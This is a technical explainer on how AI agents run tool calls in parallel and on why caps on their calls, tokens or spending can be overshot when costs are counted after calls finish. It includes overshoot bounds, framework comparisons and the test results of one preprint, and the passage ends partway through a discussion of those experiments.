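# Parallel tool calls by AI agents and limits on their combined actions

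## How an agent comes to have many calls running at once

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, works on a task by using other software as well as writing text. It may search the web, edit files, run commands, send messages or buy things. These actions take money or computing time, and some change records in ways that are hard to reverse, so the people who run agents usually set a cap on the total. A cap is simple to enforce when an agent takes one action at a time, because a program can compare the total so far with the cap before each action. But agents now often have several actions running at once, and some products run hundreds of agents in parallel on one task. This makes the total harder to control, because a counter that adds up only finished actions leaves out the ones still running.

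### One call, from request to result

A language model only produces output, so it cannot look up the weather in Paris by itself. But it can write a tool call, which is a request for outside software to run a named function with given arguments. The program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results is called the harness.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange between harness and model in five steps, using the weather in Paris as its example. The harness first sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model responds with a tool call instead of an answer, giving the name `get_weather`, the argument "Paris" and an identifier. The harness then runs the function, which sends a request to a weather service and waits for the reply. When the service returns 25 degrees, the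 harness sends the model a second request containing the tool list, the original question, the call and the result, which the identifier links to its call. The model then either answers the user or requests more calls, which repeats the cycle. A turn is one model response and the execution of the tool calls it requests, and a long task takes many turns.

Of these five steps, only the third, running the function, affects the outside world. Until then the tool call is just text, and the harness can still refuse it. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* requires only that a harness that skips a call return a result marked as an error, with a brief explanation. Once the harness sends the request, the call is in progress, or "in flight", until its result and cost are recorded. During that time the cost may be unknown. A search may have a fixed price, but the cost of a command that rents a server for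 a calculation depends on how long the calculation takes.

### Three calls in one turn

Suppose a user asks an agent to check flights, hotels and the weather for a weekend in Lisbon. None of the three look-ups needs the result of another, so the model can put all three tool calls into one response. OpenAI tells developers that a response can hold zero, one or several calls, and that a harness should assume several. If the look-ups take 2, 3 and 4 seconds, the user waits about 9 seconds when the harness runs them one after another and about 4 seconds when it runs them at the same time.

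| Look-up | Duration | Run one after another | Run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2 s | from 0 to 2 s | from 0 to 2 s |
| Hotels | 3 s | from 2 to 5 s | from 0 to 3 s |
| Weather | 4 s | from 5 to 9 s | from 0 to 4 s |

The calls take 9 seconds in sequence, the sum of their durations, and 4 seconds in parallel, the duration of the longest call. For independent calls with durations t₁ to tₙ, the wait is t₁ + … + tₙ in sequence and max(t₁, …, tₙ) in parallel, so the saving tends to grow with the number of calls, though one slow call can remove much of it. Parallel tool calls are two or more tool calls whose executions overlap in time. If three calls arrive in one response and the harness runs them one by one, they are a batch but are not parallel.

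Batching saves time even when the calls run one after another, because the model has to respond less often. The three look-ups take four responses if the model makes one call per response (three with a call and one with the answer), but only two if it batches them. If each response takes 2 seconds (an assumed figure), the whole job takes 17 seconds with single calls, 13 with a batch run in sequence and 8 with a batch run in parallel. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) also describes the drawback of single calls as one extra round trip per call. Every round trip also sends the conversation so far to the model again, which adds to the tokens (word fragments) that providers bill for.

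A model has less information when it requests calls in parallel. Anthropic requires the harness to return all the results of a batch together, in the next message, so the model has requested the hotel and weather look-ups before it sees what the flight look-up returned or cost. It can't stop after an expensive first result, as it could if it made one call at a time. A batch can also mistakenly include a call that depends on another that has not finished. That call fails, and Claude issues it again on the next turn, which adds a call to the total. Anthropic advises that independent, read-only operations are usually safe to run in parallel, and that tools with side effects, shared state or a required order may be better run in sequence.

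### Three sources of overlap

Overlapping calls are easiest to oversee when they arrive as a batch in a single response. The harness receives the whole batch before it starts any call, so it can check the number of calls, the functions and the arguments. But the batch doesn't show what each tool does internally. The "batch tool" in Anthropic's example exists only to wrap calls to other tools, so the response contains one call, which the developer's code unpacks into several. The developer can count those calls, but if an outside service does the unpacking on its own machines, the harness records only one.

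The second source is sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, each sub-agent has its own context window (the text that the model works from) and sends its own requests, which count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The parent agent makes one tool call and gets back a summary, but producing that summary may take dozens of model responses and tool calls. When several sub-agents run in parallel, their calls overlap even if each sub-agent makes only one at a time. Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, also starts sub-agents in parallel, waits for all the results and combines them. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that such runs use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs, since each sub-agent does its own model and tool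 work.

A harness that runs the parent and all its sub-agents can count everything they do, but it doesn't necessarily keep a single count. In OpenClaw, another agent harness, each session has its own limit on how many ordinary sub-agents it can run at once, which is eight by default. If a sub-agent starts its own sub-agents, they count toward its limit, not the parent's. So if a session starts eight sub-agents and each starts eight more, 72 sub-agents are running, but the session's own count is eight.

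The third source is separate runs that share one account or budget. Two colleagues might each start an agent, or a scheduled job might begin while yesterday's is still running. Each run has its own harness, and neither harness has a record of the other's calls, yet both runs draw on the same allowance. The model provider can track usage across runs. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a maximum monthly cost and a maximum number of requests per period, which the company enforces across a customer's whole organization, and customers can add limits for individual workspaces. But the provider counts only the use of its own service. If an agent's tools also book hotels or rent servers from other companies, someone has to add those companies' charges to the provider's figures to find the total.

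### Settings that permit or forbid parallel calls

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow several tool calls per response by default, and both let developers turn this off. In OpenAI's interface, setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits each response to one call. LangChain's *How to disable parallel tool calling* demonstrates this with an older model, GPT-4o mini. When told to call an addition tool twice, the model returned two calls under the default setting and one with the setting at false. The demonstration uses a single prompt, which is too little to measure the setting's reliability. OpenAI also excludes its built-in tools from parallel batches, although on supported models from GPT-5 onward, a developer's own functions can run in parallel while built-in tools are available.

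Anthropic's switch for turning off parallel calls is `disable_parallel_tool_use`, which goes inside `tool_choice`, the part of a request that determines whether the model may or must use a tool. Under the ordinary setting, where the model may answer in plain text, the switch limits each response to at most one call. If the request forces tool use, the response contains exactly one call, though several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5, do not support forced use. The developer has to include the switch in the request whose response will contain the calls. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* gives setting it too late as the likely cause when it seems to have no effect.

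These switches limit only how many calls one response can contain. An agent restricted to one call per response can still start a background sub-agent on one turn and a second on the next, while the first is working. Neither switch controls how a batch of calls is run. Anthropic leaves the order of execution to the developer, except for its computer-use and browser tools, where the harness must run the calls in the order given and stop at the first failure.

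OpenHands, an open-source harness for software agents, sets `tool_concurrency_limit` to 1 by default, so if a model's response contains five calls, the harness runs them one at a time. OpenHands' *Parallel Tool Execution* explains that parallel execution is still experimental and can lead to race conditions or unexpected behavior in tools that share state. A race condition is a fault whose outcome depends on the order in which overlapping operations run. If two calls edit the same file, each may read the old version, and whichever writes last erases the other's change. The same documentation warns of deadlocks, in which calls wait on resources that other calls are holding, and of running out of memory or network connections. The stated reasons concern correct results and a stable machine rather than spending, but a harness that finishes each call before starting the next also has an up-to-date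 spending total at every step.

When developers raise the OpenHands limit, the new limit applies to each agent separately. In the documentation's example, the main agent may run eight tools at once, and it delegates to three sub-agents that may each run four. The sub-agents can therefore have 12 calls running while the main agent's three delegations are also in progress, for a total of 15. If the main agent delegated to eight such sub-agents at once, the total could reach 40.

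### The scale of current systems

Model developers are encouraging agents to run more calls at once. Anthropic offers customers prompt wording for agents that make too few calls in parallel, including the instruction to "err on the side of maximizing parallel tool calls". In Agent Swarm, a product from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, an orchestrator model divides a task among sub-agents. Moonshot trains the orchestrator with rewards for the quality of the result, the share of sub-tasks completed and the parallelism it achieves.

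Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gave a limit of 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. For Kimi K2.6, released that April, the limit was 300 sub-agents at once and more than 4,000 tool calls per task, according to the company's *Agent Swarm*. That is about 13 calls per sub-agent. The company claims the system works about 4.5 times faster than a single agent. It measures speed in "critical steps", which depend on the slowest sub-agent at each stage, for the same reason that the Lisbon look-ups take 4 seconds and not 9. The speed-up varies considerably by task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Moonshot AI reports about 40% fewer critical steps, a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times. All these figures come from the developer.

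Claude Code reaches a similar scale by another route. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script, and a separate program runs it and starts the sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes runs with dozens to hundreds of agents. By default, up to 16 agents work at once, though users can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 256. A run can start up to 1,000 agents in total. A limit of one call per response would not prevent this, because the model needs only one launch to start all the agents, each of which makes its own tool calls.

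Jarred Sumner used such workflows to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the language Rust, about 750,000 lines in eleven days. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes hundreds of agents working in parallel on the translation, with two reviewers for each file. At the present default, only 16 of those agents would run at once while the rest waited. But even 16 agents with one call each have 16 calls in progress whose costs are not yet in any total, and at Moonshot AI's ceiling the number is 300. To keep the total within a cap, whoever set it has to decide whether another call may start before those costs are known.

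## What a limit counts: turns, calls, tokens, money or effects

A limit on an agent usually counts turns, tool calls, tokens, money or effects, which are changes in the outside world such as emails sent or files deleted. It restricts only what it counts. An agent limited to ten turns can make 80 calls if it makes eight per turn, and a single call can delete a thousand files if it runs a script.

### Turns and calls

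A turn limit is the easiest to build, because the harness sends every request to the model and can count them. It works well against loops. Pydantic's *Agents*, the guide to the Python framework Pydantic AI, has an example in which a tool fails every time and prompts the model to retry. With a limit of three requests, the run ends before the fourth.

But one turn can contain many calls. If a run may last T turns and each response may contain up to w calls, the run can make up to T × w calls, so 10 turns with 8 calls each make 80 calls. If nothing limits w, a turn limit sets no useful limit on calls. TanStack's *maxIterations*, the reference page for a turn limit in a JavaScript toolkit, warns about this and recommends a separate check before each call for anyone who needs to limit the total number of calls.

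Some developers limit w directly. MemberJunction, an application platform with its own agent harness, does this for one group of tools. The harness runs up to a fixed number of these calls per response and reports the rest to the model as skipped, so the model can request them again on the next turn. The developers set this limit because a single response could otherwise start any amount of work, and some of these calls include a complete model request of their own.

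A limit on calls removes the dependence on w, but frameworks differ in which calls they count. Pydantic AI counts only successful calls, according to its reference pages, but a failed call can still have an effect. If a booking request times out, for example, the hotel may have reserved the room anyway. Retries can also go uncounted. LangChain's open-source agent framework has an add-on that retries a failed tool call up to twice by default, so a counter of the model's requests can record one call when there were three attempts.

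The effect of a limit also depends on the period it covers. LangChain's call limit can apply to a run, which covers one user message and the agent's work on it, or to a thread, which is the whole conversation. A run limit of 20 allows 100 calls over five messages. A thread limit caps the total across messages, but only if the developer saves the agent's state between runs. Agno, another agent framework, applies its limit to the full run rather than to each request within it, according to its documentation.

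A limit may also cover only one tool. Supermodel Tools' *tool_call_limit.py*, a published copy of LangChain's source code, has a separate count for each tool name and another for all tools together. Capping searches at five therefore doesn't limit the agent's use of other tools.

### Limits that apply to each agent

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming agent whose sub-agents each have their own iteration budget, which stops any one of them from running forever. The total number of iterations still depends on both the number of agents and the size of each budget.

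Suppose every agent makes N calls and starts k sub-agents, down to depth d. The main agent is at depth 0, and agents at depth d start no others. There are k agents at depth 1, k² at depth 2 and so on, so the total number of calls is

N(1 + k + k² + … + k^d).

With N = 20, k = 5 and d = 2, the numbers are:

| Depth | Agents | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 500 |
| Total | 31 | 620 |

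The 31 agents have made 620 calls in total, with no agent making more than 20. If each launch takes one call, 30 of the 620 calls only start sub-agents. The deepest level accounts for 500 calls, so adding another level increases the total sharply. With d = 3, there are 156 agents and 3,120 calls. Raising N from 20 to 25 at the original depth increases the total only to 775.

In this formula, k is the number of sub-agents that an agent starts over the whole run. A limit of five sub-agents at once does not limit k, because the agent can start a new one whenever another finishes. For example, Claude Code's default limit of 16 agents at once still lets a dynamic workflow start 1,000 agents in total. At 20 calls each, those agents could make 20,000 calls.

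*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends capping each sub-agent's steps, tokens and time, and setting a budget for the whole fleet. Only the fleet budget keeps the total limit the same as the number of agents grows.

### The longest chain of steps

Some limits apply to the length of a run and not to the amount of work in it. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) does this with critical steps, the measure behind the company's claims about speed. The report divides a run into stages. In each stage the main agent takes some steps, typically one, and may start a group of sub-agents in parallel. Moonshot adds the main agent's steps to those of the longest-running sub-agent, then sums over all stages t:

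critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)).

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number sub-agent i takes. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the sub-agent that takes the most steps adds to the count. If the main agent takes one step and starts one sub-agent that takes 10, the stage has 11 critical steps and 11 steps in total. With 100 such sub-agents, it still has 11 critical steps but 1,001 steps in total.

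Moonshot limits both training and evaluation by critical steps instead of total steps because it wants the model to divide work in ways that save time. According to its report, extra sub-agents gain little under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. But they also add nothing to the count unless one of them runs longest, so the limit doesn't cap total steps. Moonshot also rewards completed sub-tasks during training to discourage "spurious parallelism", in which the main agent starts many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, but this reward doesn't cap the total either.

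Moonshot's evaluations also limited the steps of each agent. The announcement on Kimi's website gives a maximum of 15 steps for the main agent and 100 for each sub-agent on BrowseComp, the web research test. If the main agent started 100 sub-agents in one stage and every agent used all its steps, the run would have 115 critical steps and 10,015 steps in total. The announcement describes swarms that make up to 1,500 tool calls. At one call per step, the step limits alone would allow more than six times as many.

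A time limit also doesn't count how many agents are working at once. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex on building whole code repositories. Runs were capped at four hours by default, and one setup asked the main agent to use up to 20 sub-agents. Twenty sub-agents working for the full four hours would do 80 hours of work before the limit stopped them.

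### Programs inside one call

Even a count of every call by every agent can miss most of the actions, because one call can do many things. For example, a model with a tool that runs shell commands or Python code can write a short loop that emails each of 500 customers on a list. The harness records one call, however long the list is.

Sometimes the harness can find the number to count in the call's arguments. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a paper on agents that direct the reasoning of other agents, describes a tool named `run_workers` that starts between 1 and 32 sub-agents in parallel, with the number set by the model. Ten calls can start up to 320 sub-agents, but a harness could read the argument and count a call that starts 32 sub-agents as 32 instead of one.

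That approach doesn't work for every script. The number of repetitions may depend on a file or web page that the script reads while running, and no method can determine for every program how often it will perform an action. The harness can instead count actions outside the program, for example by sending all email through a single service that keeps a total. A tight limit on calls may make scripts more common, since a model whose instructions state the limit can get more done by putting many actions into one call.

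### Tokens, money and effects

Tokens measure the model's own work. Every turn of every agent uses them, so a token total across all agents includes the sub-agents without a formula. But the number of output tokens is known only when the response arrives. Pydantic AI checks its request limit before each request but its token limits after each response, because that is where the provider reports the counts. In Pydantic's example, a developer allows 10 output tokens and asks for a paragraph about the capital of Italy. The response uses 32 tokens, and the framework raises an error only after the model has produced them all.

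Pydantic AI has an optional setting that counts tokens in advance, but only input tokens, for several providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It is off by default because it may add an extra request for each model request. A token count is also a poor measure of a tool call's consequences. A command that deletes a database might take 50 tokens, while harmlessly reading a long web page might take 50,000.

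A limit on money can cover model use, paid searches and rented servers together, and it is often what the person paying for the agent wants. It requires a price for every item, which can be complicated even for tokens. Pydantic AI keeps separate counts of ordinary input tokens, output tokens, audio tokens, and tokens written to or read from a cache. Pydantic warns that adding up the usage of several requests before calculating the price breaks some price calculations, so a harness that needs an exact total has to price each request separately.

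Harmful actions can cost very little. At an assumed price of a hundredth of a cent per email, a $10 budget pays for 100,000 emails. Deleting a file usually costs nothing, so a spending limit doesn't prevent it.

A cap on effects limits these actions directly. It might allow 50 emails and three bookings, for example. The cap holds whether the actions come from separate calls, one script or a dozen sub-agents, provided that every route to the effect passes through the same counter. But someone has to decide in advance which effects matter and how to count them, and a cap on emails doesn't limit bookings. Developers can cover some of these gaps by combining units. Pydantic AI, for example, accepts limits on requests, tokens and tool calls for the same run.

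### A batch larger than the remaining allowance

If a limit allows one more tool call and the model's next response contains three, the harness can run one and refuse the other two, refuse all three, or run all three and exceed the limit.

Running one call uses the whole allowance without exceeding the cap. This suits independent look-ups, where one result is better than none, although the first call in the batch may not be the most useful. It is less suitable for actions that need to be done together, since a traveler with a paid flight to Lisbon and no hotel may be worse off than one with neither.

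Refusing all three calls avoids half-finished work and keeps the last call available. If the harness explains the refusal, the model can use another turn to choose the call it needs most. If the harness ends the run instead, the last call goes unused.

If one call remains under the cap and a response requests three, running all three exceeds the cap by two. This happens when a harness checks the total only between turns. Because a turn begins only if at least one call remains, a single agent that makes up to w calls per response can exceed the cap by at most w − 1. A developer may accept that excess for cheap, read-only calls to let the task finish, but not for payments.

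Agno runs only as many calls in the batch as the limit allows. Pydantic AI adds the requested calls to the count before it runs any tool, and refuses the whole batch if the total exceeds the limit. In the guide's example, the limit is one and the model requests two calls, so the framework executes neither and ends the run with an error.

LangChain lets the developer choose between three settings for handling calls over the limit. Under "continue", the default, the calls within the limit run, the others return error messages, and the model carries on. Under "error", the framework raises an exception. Under "end", it stops the agent and adds a message explaining why.

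LangChain's developers had trouble deciding what "end" mode should do with the rest of a batch. Supermodel Tools' *test_parallel_tool_calls_with_limit_end_mode()* reproduces a LangChain test in which the model requests three searches with a limit of one. None of the searches runs, even though the first was within the limit. The two excess calls get error messages, and the first gets no result.

If the developer had limited only one tool and the batch also contained a call to another, "end" failed with a `NotImplementedError`, Python's error for a missing feature. Supermodel Tools' *test_middleware_end_behavior_with_unrelated_parallel_tool_calls()* includes the developers' reason. In that test, the software could not both stop the agent, as it should when a search has passed its limit, and run a calculator call in the same batch, as it should because that call has no limit.

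LangChain's reference page now describes a simpler rule. The agent stops, and each other pending call gets a message explaining that it did not run. Every call then has an entry in the conversation, which makes it easier to work out later what happened. But LangChain's guide to built-in add-ons and the comments in version 1.4.0 of its JavaScript package still give the `NotImplementedError` for "end". Anyone who relies on the setting should test it in their installed version.

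With three calls requested and one remaining, the documented outcomes are as follows:

| Framework and setting | Calls run | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, "continue" | 1 | The model gets two error messages and carries on |
| LangChain, "error" | 0 | An exception stops the agent |
| LangChain, "end", in the reference page | 0 | Each call gets a message and the agent stops |
| Agno | 1 | The excess calls do not run |
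| Pydantic AI | 0 | An error ends the run |

None of these outcomes depends on timing, so an oversized batch is not a race condition. If the harness has already counted u calls, the batch contains b calls and the cap is L, the harness can determine exactly whether u + b exceeds L before anything runs. It then needs a policy for handling the excess. LangChain's `NotImplementedError` also reflected a gap in policy, since the software had a full list of the pending calls.

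A harness can compare a batch with the remaining limit exactly only if it can count the unit in advance, as it can with calls but not with the tokens of a future response. Nothing else must add to the total between the check and the start of the batch. If two agents share a limit with one call left, both can check the count before either runs its call, and together they will exceed the limit.

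## Why calls in progress escape a count taken afterwards

Two agents that share a limit can exceed it together even if the harness checks the total before every call. This can happen when the harness adds a call to the total only after the call has finished, because any check before then uses a total that leaves the call out.

### Three searches and one total

Suppose three sub-agents, A, B and C, share a cap of $10 and have spent $9.60 so far. Each requests a paid search that costs $0.30. Before sending a search, the harness reads the recorded total and checks that another $0.30 would fit under the cap. The cap leaves room for one search, which would bring the total to $9.90, but not for two. Each search takes four to six seconds.

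| Time | Event | Recorded total | Recorded total plus searches in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The harness checks and sends A's search | $9.60 | $9.90 |
| 0.01 s | The harness checks and sends B's search | $9.60 | $10.20 |
| 0.02 s | The harness checks and sends C's search | $9.60 | $10.50 |
| 4 s | A's search finishes | $9.90 | $10.50 |
| 5 s | B's search finishes | $10.20 | $10.50 |
| 6 s | C's search finishes | $10.50 | $10.50 |

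All three checks compare $9.60 + $0.30 with $10 and pass. After 0.02 seconds the agents have committed $10.50, but the recorded total stays below the cap until B's search finishes at 5 seconds. Any other search requested in the first four seconds would have passed too.

Programmers call this a check-then-act race. If A's search had finished before the harness checked B's, the recorded total would have been $9.90 and the harness would have refused B. So the same three requests can stay within the cap or exceed it, depending on when they arrive.

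The fault is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program acts on information that has changed since it checked. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on such errors in agents. One found them common across ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action. When agents share a budget, they cause the change themselves, because each agent's new call makes the total out of date for the others.

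In many programs, the gap between a check and the action that depends on it lasts a fraction of a millisecond, so a race condition may appear only once in thousands of runs. When calls are counted only after they finish, the gap lasts as long as the call. If two agents start four-second searches within four seconds of each other, the second agent's check won't include the first search. Testing one agent at a time will never trigger the fault, but running twenty at once may trigger it whenever the total is near the cap.

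Parallel agents can exceed a shared spending limit even when every cost is recorded correctly. pkg.go.dev's *budget* (2026) documents a small package in the Go programming language that keeps one spending record for a group of agents. If several calls finish together, the package retries its updates until the record includes every cost. But in the default mode, it adds these costs after the limit checks, so agents that start together can all read the same total below the limit and then exceed it together.

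A badly written counter can also lose costs, just as two calls that edit the same file can erase each other's changes. If A's and B's $0.30 searches finish at the same moment, the harness may read a total of $9.60 for both and write back $9.90 twice, when the total should be $10.20.

Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) reports this fault in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. A gateway is a program that relays requests to model providers and can enforce limits on them. In one bug report it summarizes, five simultaneous requests used 663 tokens against a limit of 100 per minute because all five had read a total of zero. As of March 2026, LiteLLM's developers had not adopted a proposed fix for the race condition in its budget counters.

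### How large the overshoot can be

Let L be the cap, R the recorded total, w the largest number of calls in progress at any moment, and c the most any one call can cost. A call counts as in progress until the harness has added its cost to R.

The simplest check admits a call whenever R is below L. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes a gateway that works this way, rejecting an agent's next model request once the agent's spending has reached its limit.

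To find the worst case, consider the last call that the harness admits. At that moment R is less than L. Every earlier call is either in R already or still in progress, and at most w calls are in progress, including the new one. Together they cost at most w × c. The harness admits nothing later, so

final total < L + w × c,

and the overshoot is less than w × c.

A stricter check adds an estimate of the new call's cost, e, and admits the call only if R + e ≤ L. The harness in the search example did this. If e is at least as large as the actual cost, the recorded total and the new call fit under the cap together. Only the other calls in progress can take the total past it, and there are at most w − 1 of those. So

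final total ≤ L + (w − 1) × c,

and the overshoot is at most (w − 1) × c. When calls run one at a time, w is 1 and the overshoot is zero.

With a cap of $10 and searches that cost $0.30, the worst cases are as follows:

| Check before each search | Searches at once | Bound on overshoot | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total is below the cap | 1 | less than $0.30 | from $9.99 to $10.29 |
| Total is below the cap | 3 | less than $0.90 | from $9.99 to $10.89 |
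| Total plus estimate fits | 1 | $0 | from $9.70 to $10.00 |
| Total plus estimate fits | 3 | $0.60 | from $9.70 to $10.60 |

The three sub-agents that started from $9.60 overshot by $0.50, a little less than the worst case of $0.60. The five LiteLLM requests also fit the formula for the simpler check. They averaged about 133 tokens each, so w × c is at least 663 tokens, and they exceeded the limit by 563 tokens.

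Adding the estimate lowers the bound on the overshoot by the cost of one call, however many calls run at once. This removes the whole overshoot for a single agent that makes one call at a time, but very little of it for a large group. If each agent makes one $0.30 search at a time, the bound falls from $4.80 to $4.50 for the 16 agents that Claude Code's workflows run at once by default, and from $90 to $89.70 for the 300 sub-agents of Kimi K2.6.

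The estimate has so little effect because the harness discards it after one comparison, so the next caller's check doesn't include it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes this kind of check, which "holds no quota", from a reservation, which sets an amount aside before the call starts. A harness can also avoid the shared total by giving each sub-agent its own allowance, which in *Concordat* (2026) comes out of its parent's.

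Neither bound depends on the size of the cap or the length of the run. A run of 20,000 calls can overshoot by no more than a run of 200 if both have the same number of calls in progress at once. A fixed overshoot matters more when the cap is small, since $4.80 is 48% of a $10 cap but less than half a percent of a $1,000 cap. Splitting a monthly budget into daily ones can increase the total excess, because the agents can overshoot once each day.

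Both bounds assume that no call costs more than c. The bound of zero for sequential calls also requires an estimate that isn't too low. If a call costs $0.20 more than its estimate, even a single agent can exceed the cap by $0.20. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Separate ITPM / OTPM Rate Limits* describes this problem in a newer feature that counts output tokens in advance. If a request sets no maximum length for its answer, the gateway may count it as a quarter of the per-minute limit. Four such requests can run at once, and if their answers are long, the actual output exceeds the limit before the gateway corrects its count.

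Lost updates do more damage than a low estimate. If the counter sometimes fails to record a cost, R can stay below L while real spending keeps rising, so neither formula limits the final total.

### Costs that take longer to reach the total

A call can stay uncounted after its result has come back. Its cost may still be in a queue, or the provider may update its totals only every few minutes. These calls count as in progress when calculating the bounds, so w can be much larger than the number of calls running.

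Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (June 2026) describes a feature that blocks requests through the company's gateway once spending exceeds a budget. The gateway checks the recorded total before each request and adds the request's cost after it completes. Cloudflare calls these limits "eventually consistent", meaning that the recorded total catches up with real spending after a delay, and warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

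According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, monthly spending caps for Gemini models have a delay of about 10 minutes, and customers pay for whatever they overspend in that time. With this delay, even an agent that makes one call at a time can overshoot its cap by a lot. If each call takes two seconds, the agent finishes 300 calls in 10 minutes. At $0.30 per call, $90 of spending may be missing from the total, the same amount as if 300 agents each had one call in progress.

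The LiteLLM gateway queues spending updates before writing them to a database. LiteLLM says that when the queue reaches a set length (800 entries by default), the gateway combines entries to save memory, which may slightly delay the updates. The recorded spending total can therefore be most out of date when traffic is heaviest. If no database is connected, there is no total to check, and the gateway keeps serving requests past the budget, according to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*.

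The harness may also check too rarely. If it checks only between turns, one check admits a whole batch, so w in the formula is the size of the batch even if the calls never overlap. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineering blog post, argues that the calls in such a batch are often the hardest to undo, because an agent tends to spend most of its money on reasoning and then send an email or confirm a booking at little cost. The post gives no data on how often this happens.

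A harness that checks only before it starts a sub-agent makes c larger instead. One Rust library, whose source code is in *budget.rs* on docs.rs, starts no new agents once the spending reported by its agents crosses a limit. But agents that have already started can continue, so c becomes the cost of a whole agent. If each agent makes twenty $0.30 searches, c is $6 instead of $0.30, and three agents running together could overshoot by almost $18.

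### Tests with one agent

The preprint *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compares several of these checks on live models. Its only author, an independent researcher, tested his own tool against others. The tool, a Rust library also called Token Budgets, refuses a call in advance if the call's estimated cost doesn't fit the budget.

In the first test, a single agent kept retrying a failing step, reproducing a problem that users had reported with LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents. Khan ran each setup 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of $0.02. Three setups, using LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited only the number of steps or turns. Two others checked the cost after each call: LiteLLM's gateway, and LangGraph with a cost counter that Khan wrote to imitate a tool named AgentGuard. All five exceeded the cap in every run, while Token Budgets exceeded it in none.

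These calls were sequential, so parallelism didn't cause the overshoot. The cost counters allowed one call too many because they compared the cap only with past spending, which is the simpler check with w = 1. The step and turn limits didn't count money.

In a second test, Khan lowered the cap to $0.0054 and used models from three developers, with ten runs for each combination. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap.

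| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1395% | no completed runs |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph with Khan's cost counter | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM budget | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Token Budgets in Rust | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Under the same limit of five iterations, spending reached 80% of the cap with one model and almost 14 times the cap with another. A turn limit can keep spending down by accident when the model is cheap and its answers are short. Khan acknowledges that these limits were never meant to control spending, but includes them because developers used them for that purpose in the incident reports he collected.

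On Claude Haiku 4.5, the cost counters held spending to 168% of the cap, compared with roughly 900% to 1400% under the turn limits. Khan attributes LiteLLM's excess to the single call that crossed the threshold. The cap was about half a cent, so one call could push spending two thirds over it, whereas the same call would be a negligible excess on a $10 budget.

Token Budgets stayed under the cap in every run, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it did so by refusing the first call, so the agent did no work. The library's default estimates average about six times the actual cost, so some of the refused calls may well have fit under the cap. Checking before a call helps only if the estimate covers the actual cost. A Python version whose cruder estimates were too low spent 168% of the cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on Llama.

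The 30 runs in the first test are weaker evidence than 30 independent runs would be. Khan set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This made repeated runs almost identical, and Khan suggests treating each setup as a single observation. A separate test of Token Budgets used two models and four temperatures from 0 to 1. Its 160 runs produced no overshoot and no wrongly refused calls, which is better evidence that the pre-call check works on more than one repeated sequence.

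Khan also compared the Rust library with a four-line counter in Python that used the same estimates, again with a single agent. Neither exceeded the cap in 30 runs. This agrees with the formula, which gives zero overshoot in any programming language when calls are sequential and the estimate is sufficient.

### Three children and a missing lock

Khan tested the race itself in what the preprint calls the forgetful-operator experiment. The forgetful operator is a developer who writes a sensible budget check but forgets that several agents will use it at once. In each trial, a parent agent had three child agents that ran concurrently, and each child made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5.

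Khan measures costs in micro-cents, which he defines as $0.00001 each, or a thousandth of a cent. In most of the experiment the cap was 60 micro-cents, or $0.0006. The program estimated each call at 31 micro-cents, but in four of the five versions a call actually cost 23. Khan ran 30 trials of each version, again at temperature zero.

| Version | How the children used the budget | Cap | Children that ran | Units spent | Trials over the cap |
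|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shared total without a lock, in Python | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| B | Shared total with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| C | Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| D | Separate shares, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| E | Shared total with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

In version A, each child checked whether the estimate of 31 units would fit under the limit of 60, then recorded its actual usage after the call. All three read a total of zero, so all three went ahead, and together they used 69 units. The overshoot of 9 is well within the bound, which for three calls of 23 units is 2 × 23 = 46.

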